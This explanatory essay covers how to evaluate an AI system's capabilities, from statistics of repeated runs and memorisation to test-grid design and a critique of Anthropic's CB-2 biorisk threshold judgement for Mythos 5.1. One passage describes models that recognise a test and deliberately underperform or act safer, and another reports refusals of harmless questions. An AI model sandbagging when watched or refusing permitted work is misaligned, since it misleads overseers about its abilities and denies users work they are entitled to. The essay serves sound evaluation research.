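Gemini 4 Neon's drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random failures would produce. With a single-try accuracy of 96.8%, it would then have got all 16 answers right in only about 59% of families (0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.59). It actually did so in 85.8%, which shows that its failures are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results.

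Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack the capability, since they almost always solved at least one question in a family. That is a low standard, because a model can meet it while always failing three of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three questions had only 11 failures combined. So that variant may require something the others don't, even though the researchers had checked that all four had the same logic. The variants can also have different right answers, so differences within a family reflect variation between items as well as between wordings.

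The scores don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, and nobody tested them repeatedly or on the variants. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models should do better on ordinary easy questions.

### What a restart leaves in place

Starting a new session erases the last attempt but not the model's training, which may have included the test. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who seems able to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised every vase in the test. He would be useful to an auction house that sold only those vases, but he couldn't help with a new vase. Harding and Sharadin also cite a real case in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of causes and effects that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

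New questions can reveal memorisation in an AI system, as they can in animals, but repeating a memorised question can't. Kelly and colleagues therefore keep 432 of their 544 questions private.

However, the new questions have to differ enough from the old ones, because a model may be able to adapt answers to similar problems in its training data. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test of analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Mitchell and Martha Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse. These models had evidently relied partly on the familiar alphabet.

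Memorisation makes a model look more capable than it is, and poor *elicitation* makes it look less capable. Elicitation means drawing out an ability through prompts, tools or further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming benchmark with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more. People may also find better methods after a model's release. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step". As with animals, a model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

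Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models fairly by testing each one in the conditions where it does best, even if those conditions differ. This makes sense for comparing weights, but a buyer who can't change the set-up should test every model in that set-up.

Further training is harder to classify because it changes the weights, which on Harding and Sharadin's account creates a new model. They suggest that if a very small amount of training brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already. The amount of training needed could then measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

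A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Voudouris and colleagues separate a task's demands from its *incentives*, which make a behaviour more or less likely. Signs that someone is monitoring the model are an incentive. If the model notices them, it may hold back and look less capable than it is, or behave better and look safer than it is.

Repetition can make this error worse. A restarted model can recognise the same test and underperform again, so a thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of its performance on recognised tests rather than its capability. A better check is to present the same items once openly as a test and once as ordinary work. If the success rates differ although the demands are the same, something other than capability is affecting them. Equal rates don't rule out underperformance, because the model may have recognised both versions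 as tests.

### When does a model have a capability?

The interim safety report notes that AI researchers have no widely accepted definition of "capability". Philosophers and psychologists start from a distinction Noam Chomsky drew for language in 1965 between *competence*, which is what someone is able to do, and *performance*, which is what they do on a particular occasion. If Kevin can detect forgeries, he still has that competence when he is distracted or the light is bad, but he may perform poorly.

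Harding and Sharadin think that one simple definition of a model's capability, reliable success under some set of conditions, is too broad. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will be right every time without doing any addition.

They propose instead that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model counts as trying to add if addition best explains its output, even if it has no intentions. The evaluator can check this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by changing "plus" to "the sum of", which shouldn't. The model in the example fails the check because it answers 57 to both sums.

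This definition treats refusals differently from wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 57 correctly and gets 3 wrong. Its score is 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. If it refused 98 questions and got the other two right, its success rate would be 100%, but two attempts are very little evidence.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on Humanity's First Exam, even though the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting them is right for predicting what users will get, but Harding and Sharadin's method would exclude them when judging what the model can do.

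If a developer trains a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Their definition then implies that the model has the ability, but most people would say that the training had removed it.

Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and offer a possible fix: some action that would lead to success must be practically available to the model. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce the relevant text. This would handle the extreme case, but competence would then depend partly on the model's tendencies, which the original definition kept separate from competence.

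Some philosophers define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that this approach shares some of the problems of the older "would succeed if it tried" analysis that Harding and Sharadin build on.

Voudouris and colleagues also treat capabilities as dispositions, but they don't define them through trying. They would measure a model's capability by finding how its chance of success changes as task demands increase, much as we measure a glass's fragility by finding the force that breaks it. The result is a curve, like the characteristic curves described earlier, instead of a yes or no. The evaluator has to hold incentives constant so that refusals and holding back don't distort the curve, and also has to know which demands matter. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI research has no mature theory of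 these demands.

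## What would an evaluation of one AI system have to include?

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a particular AI system can answer customers' questions about their policies. The company needs an individual-level evaluation because it doesn't need to know how the system compares with others.

The company should first record the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools, effort setting and token budget, and keep them the same throughout the evaluation. Otherwise a change in the system can be mistaken for a result. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, regularly gives models the same 542 biology prompts to see which ones they refuse. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. An evaluator who ran half a test before the jump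 and half after it would in effect have tested two systems.

Next, the company has to state the capability it wants to measure and the rival explanations for success. For example, the capability might be working out whether a claim is covered when the answer depends on several clauses. A system could also get answers right by memorising standard policies, picking the clause that shares the most words with the question, or always answering "covered". If 70% of the claims in the test are covered, that last strategy scores 70%. Burden and colleagues missed both imitators because their statistical model left out the rule the imitators followed, and the company would make the same mistake if it never considered these strategies.

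### A grid of demands

To answer the questions, the system has to at least find the relevant clauses in the text and then combine them. The company could use policies of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, with answers that depend on 1, 2, 4 or 8 clauses. Pairing every length with every number of clauses gives 16 combinations, and 50 questions for each makes 800 in total.

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n questions is

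$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a cell's true rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 36% and 64%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions. The company can also average over the four lengths, which gives 200 questions for each number of clauses and a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

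In real policies, the two demands tend to rise together, because longer documents contain more clauses that affect one another. If the company used only real policies, it might fill only the four cells in which both demands are at the same level. The table shows how two invented systems would do, one limited only by the number of clauses and the other only by the length of the text.

| Clauses | Length (tokens) | System limited by clauses | System limited by length |
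|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 64,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 64,000 | 95% | 10% |

The two systems have the same success rates in the first four rows. If the company used all 800 questions on those rows, it would measure those rates very precisely but still couldn't tell which kind of system it had. Splitting long policies into short extracts would solve the second system's problem but wouldn't help the first, so the company needs to know which it has. Twenty questions with eight clauses in a short text would be enough to tell them apart, since the first system would get about 2 right and the second about 19.

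The grid also helps show how the demands combine. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of finding the clauses and an 80% chance of combining them. It will succeed 64% of the time if it can fail at either step independently, but 80% of the time if only the harder step matters. With 50 questions, that gap is only a little over twice the standard error, so it would be worth adding more questions to that cell.

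A full grid is practical only for a few demands. Three demands at four levels each need 64 cells, and 18 demands would need about 69 billion. Evaluators with many demands have to rely on a statistical model to predict results for the combinations they didn't test.

The levels should run from almost certain success to almost certain failure. If the system gets 95% right even in the hardest cell, the company knows that the system's limit lies beyond the test but not how far. The test also needs very easy questions, because a system that fails them may be giving its answers in the wrong format, in which case its failures on hard questions are no evidence about its reasoning.

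### Controls and repeats

For every rival explanation, the evaluation needs some items on which that explanation and the capability predict different results. Policies with invented terms would detect a system that has memorised standard terms. Irrelevant clauses that repeat the question's words would detect word matching, and equal numbers of covered and uncovered claims would limit a system that always answers "covered" to 50% accuracy. The control tests that Rane and colleagues borrowed from animal research in *Position* follow the same logic. The company could also present some questions as ordinary customer messages, in case the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

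Repeated runs show whether failures come from chance or from particular questions, but they can't replace more questions. Suppose the company runs each of the 50 questions in a cell six times, and the system gets 50% right overall. If it had a 50% chance of solving each question, the standard error from the 300 results would be 2.9 points. If it always solved half of the questions and always failed the rest, the extra runs would leave the standard error for new questions of the same kind at 7 points.

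### What does no success in 60 trials show?

Some evaluators hope to find that a system can't do something dangerous. If its chance of success is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So 60 failures rule out a success rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lower limits take many more trials:

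| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A 5% success rate may not be reassuring, because someone who could make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty trials could be ten tasks run six times each. If the system either solves a given task every time or fails it every time, the evaluator has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%.

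Even with 60 separate tasks, the limit applies only to similar tasks attempted with the same set-up. The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, and we can't infer from the data what that chance would be with better tools, a larger token budget or an expert user. A system might fail 60 times with $50 worth of tokens and succeed regularly with $500 worth. To make a claim about the larger budget, the evaluator has to test it or show how success changes as the budget grows.

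### From results to a claim

The company should choose its statistical model, including how the capabilities combine, before it sees the results. An evaluator who chooses afterwards can easily end up finding reasons for what is only noise. Even if a system's true success rate were 50% in all 16 cells, there would be a 66% chance that at least one cell's measured rate was off by 14 points or more. The company should also decide in advance what result would make it reject the system.

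The evaluation should then test the model by predicting results the model hasn't used. Randomly chosen questions would have the same mix of features as the rest, so it is better to hold back whole cells, or a type of policy that appears nowhere else in the test, and write down the expected success rate before running them.

The company should report its conclusion as a range. Suppose the best estimate is that the system has even odds of combining six clauses, but the plausible range is three to nine. If the job requires five, the system is good enough according to the best estimate, but the company doesn't know yet because the true number could be as low as three.

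Finally, the report has to state what anchors its scale. A scale that counts clauses needs little explanation, but readers can't interpret "level 3 in reasoning" unless they know what level 3 requires, who rated the questions and what success rate counts as reaching it. The evaluator also has to fix the intercept, because one system's answers aren't enough to estimate it separately from the capability.

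### Is Claude Mythos 5.1 below a danger threshold?

AI developers make a similar judgement, with higher stakes, when they decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making novel weapons.

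Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them explains why the company, which already treated the model as having reached CB-1, decided in September that it was below CB-2. The table compares the assessment with the requirements above.

| Requirement | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Fix the system | Partly met. The automated CB-2 tests used the final version, but the experts generally used an earlier one |
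| State the capability and its rivals | Met for the capability, partly for the rivals |
| Vary demands independently | Mostly not met |
| Cover levels up to failure | Met by the expert ratings, but not by the main automated tests |
| Add controls | Partly met. The data were unpublished, but Anthropic reports no team without the model |
| Repeat trials | Eight attempts per model on the automated CB-2 tasks, but few experts |
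| Commit in advance | Met for single tests, but not for the overall judgement |
| Predict held-out tasks | No such predictions reported |
| Report ranges | Met for many test scores, but not for the overall judgement |
| Name the anchor | Met. The reference point is a world-leading specialist |

Anthropic had settled its definition of CB-2 before it tested this model. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, records a change to the definition in connection with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May. The older wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording is about whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes an update to this threshold among its policy changes.

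The automated tests were the most carefully controlled part. In one, designed with the company Dyno Therapeutics, a model received RNA sequences with scores from an unexplained experiment. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology. On both parts, Mythos 5.1 passed the first of Anthropic's two benchmarks, which was to beat 75% of these people on average. One of its eight attempts also beat the best person at prediction, but eight attempts are too few to show how often it would do this. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%.

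In a second version of the task, each model could also read eight reports of earlier attempts by another model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model is getting better at building on earlier work. But the second version also raised the token budget from one million to two million and the time limit from two hours to 24. As with the insurance policies, this makes it hard to tell which change caused the improvement. A third version, with the higher limits but no reports, would show how much came from each.

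These tests gave Anthropic no reason to think the model was below the threshold. Anthropic regards the tests as necessary but insufficient, so its judgement depends mainly on people who worked with the model.

### The experts' evidence

Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it added, from 0 (nothing useful) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating from biologists was 2. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and no expert gave it 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Even if nine experts were a random sample of all qualified judges, nine ratings below 4 would be consistent with up to 28% of qualified judges giving the model a 4.

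A separate exercise compared specialists with generalists. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a fictional engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

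No teams worked unaided, so we can't tell how large the gap between a generalist and a specialist was to begin with. This weakens the apparent evidence that the model can close much of that gap. The participants' own opinions are a poor replacement for a control group.

The choice of version creates a different problem. Experts generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. This was sensible, but Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final version's, which would make the final version look safer than it is. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final version, but that the issue modestly reduces its confidence.

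Anthropic named four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying for CB-2: a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the scientific literature, and poor judgement of how specific to be in protocols and plans. It had already used the first two in its assessment of Mythos 5, and the other two emerged from expert testing of Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses may well be real obstacles to building a weapon, but Anthropic hadn't said beforehand how severe each one must be to put a model below the threshold, or whether one severe weakness would be enough.

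The LessWrong reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but they worry that Anthropic gave the model too few resources on the RNA task. They price the model's million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. People had two to three hours, so each person's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, although the reviewers put the difference at 2 to 10 times. They recommend showing how scores change with the budget, which would also address the problem with extending a result to new conditions.

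Their most serious complaint is that no outside group checked Anthropic's overall judgement. Outsiders did run parts of the testing. Dyno graded the RNA task, and the company Frontier Design Group carried out the crop exercise. But an outside group with access to the unpublished evidence could have said whether that evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

### When earlier models do the work

Anthropic's argument about Mythos 5.1 also relied on a comparison with its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the new model had made modest gains but hadn't significantly improved on the older model's disqualifying weaknesses. Biologists who had tested both models rated the new one the same or lower. The conclusion about Mythos 5.1 therefore depends on what people concluded about Mythos 5. This isn't population-level inference in the strict sense, because Anthropic didn't fit a statistical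 model to many systems' answers.

Such a comparison is sound when the new model is weaker in every way that matters. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the tests cover the relevant capabilities, Sonnet 5 must be below it too.

The argument is weaker when the new model is slightly stronger, and it weakens further each time a developer applies it to another new model. Anthropic's starting point was Mythos 5, and in June it called its decision that this model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5.1 followed in September with modest gains. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several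 of its disqualifying weaknesses. If each of three successive models were 0.3 levels stronger than the last, each gain would look modest, but the third model would be almost a full level above the starting point.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, raises this problem with the next model, Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. He agrees that it is below CB-2 but asks what number would have put it above, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He quotes Anthropic's report that graders thought people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If the tasks were comparable, that is a rise of nearly 80% in less than two months. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The feasibility score is more useful for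 judging a threshold, because graders can apply the same ten-point scale to every model, however good its predecessor was.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider safeguards than weaker models had, even though it judged both to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes making such decisions more systematic by adding warning levels between the two thresholds. Each level would depend on which obstacles to building a weapon the model removes. Removing one obstacle is a narrower capability than "replacing an expert", so it would be easier to test.

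### What does it cost, and who can write the tasks?

Running all 800 questions in the insurance test six times would cost only about $1,200, assuming each answer takes 2,000 tokens. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The policies average about 21,000 tokens, so one attempt would cost about $0.25.

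Writing the 800 questions would take far more work, 400 hours at half an hour each. The company could generate many of them from templates, but variations on one template are not independent questions, so it would also need many templates.

People who do the work are the obvious choice to write the questions. Prunty and colleagues argue that these experts are good at describing what their job requires, though they may be poor at predicting how an AI system will cope with it. They also think that building tests by hand is too slow for most organisations, so they had language models rate the demands of existing questions. The models only apply rubrics written by people, which is how Prunty and colleagues answer the objection that it is circular to measure language models on a scale set by language models. The rubrics make the method less circular, but a model could still misidentify what makes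 a question hard, so people should check a sample of the ratings.

Studies with people are the most expensive part. The crop exercise took about 160 hours of skilled work, not counting the grading. At the wages the reviewers assume, those hours would cost $24,000 to $40,000. Only a few people in the world have the expertise that defines the CB-2 threshold, so only they can write or grade the hardest CB-2 tasks with confidence. Because the tasks have to stay secret, other scientists can't easily find mistakes in them.

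Evaluators also have limited time. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test it on AI research. METR used five tasks to test the model's capabilities and said it wasn't checking whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A population-level method is better when the question is about many systems. If the insurance company wanted to choose among thirty systems every few months, it could use published results to rule out most of them and test only the best few on its own grid. Population-level methods are also well suited to tracking progress. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether its models are improving faster than before. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval of 158 to 169, which was in line with the recent trend. But to decide whether the model could replace its researchers,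 Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience of using the model for research, where it could see which parts of the researchers' work the model couldn't do.
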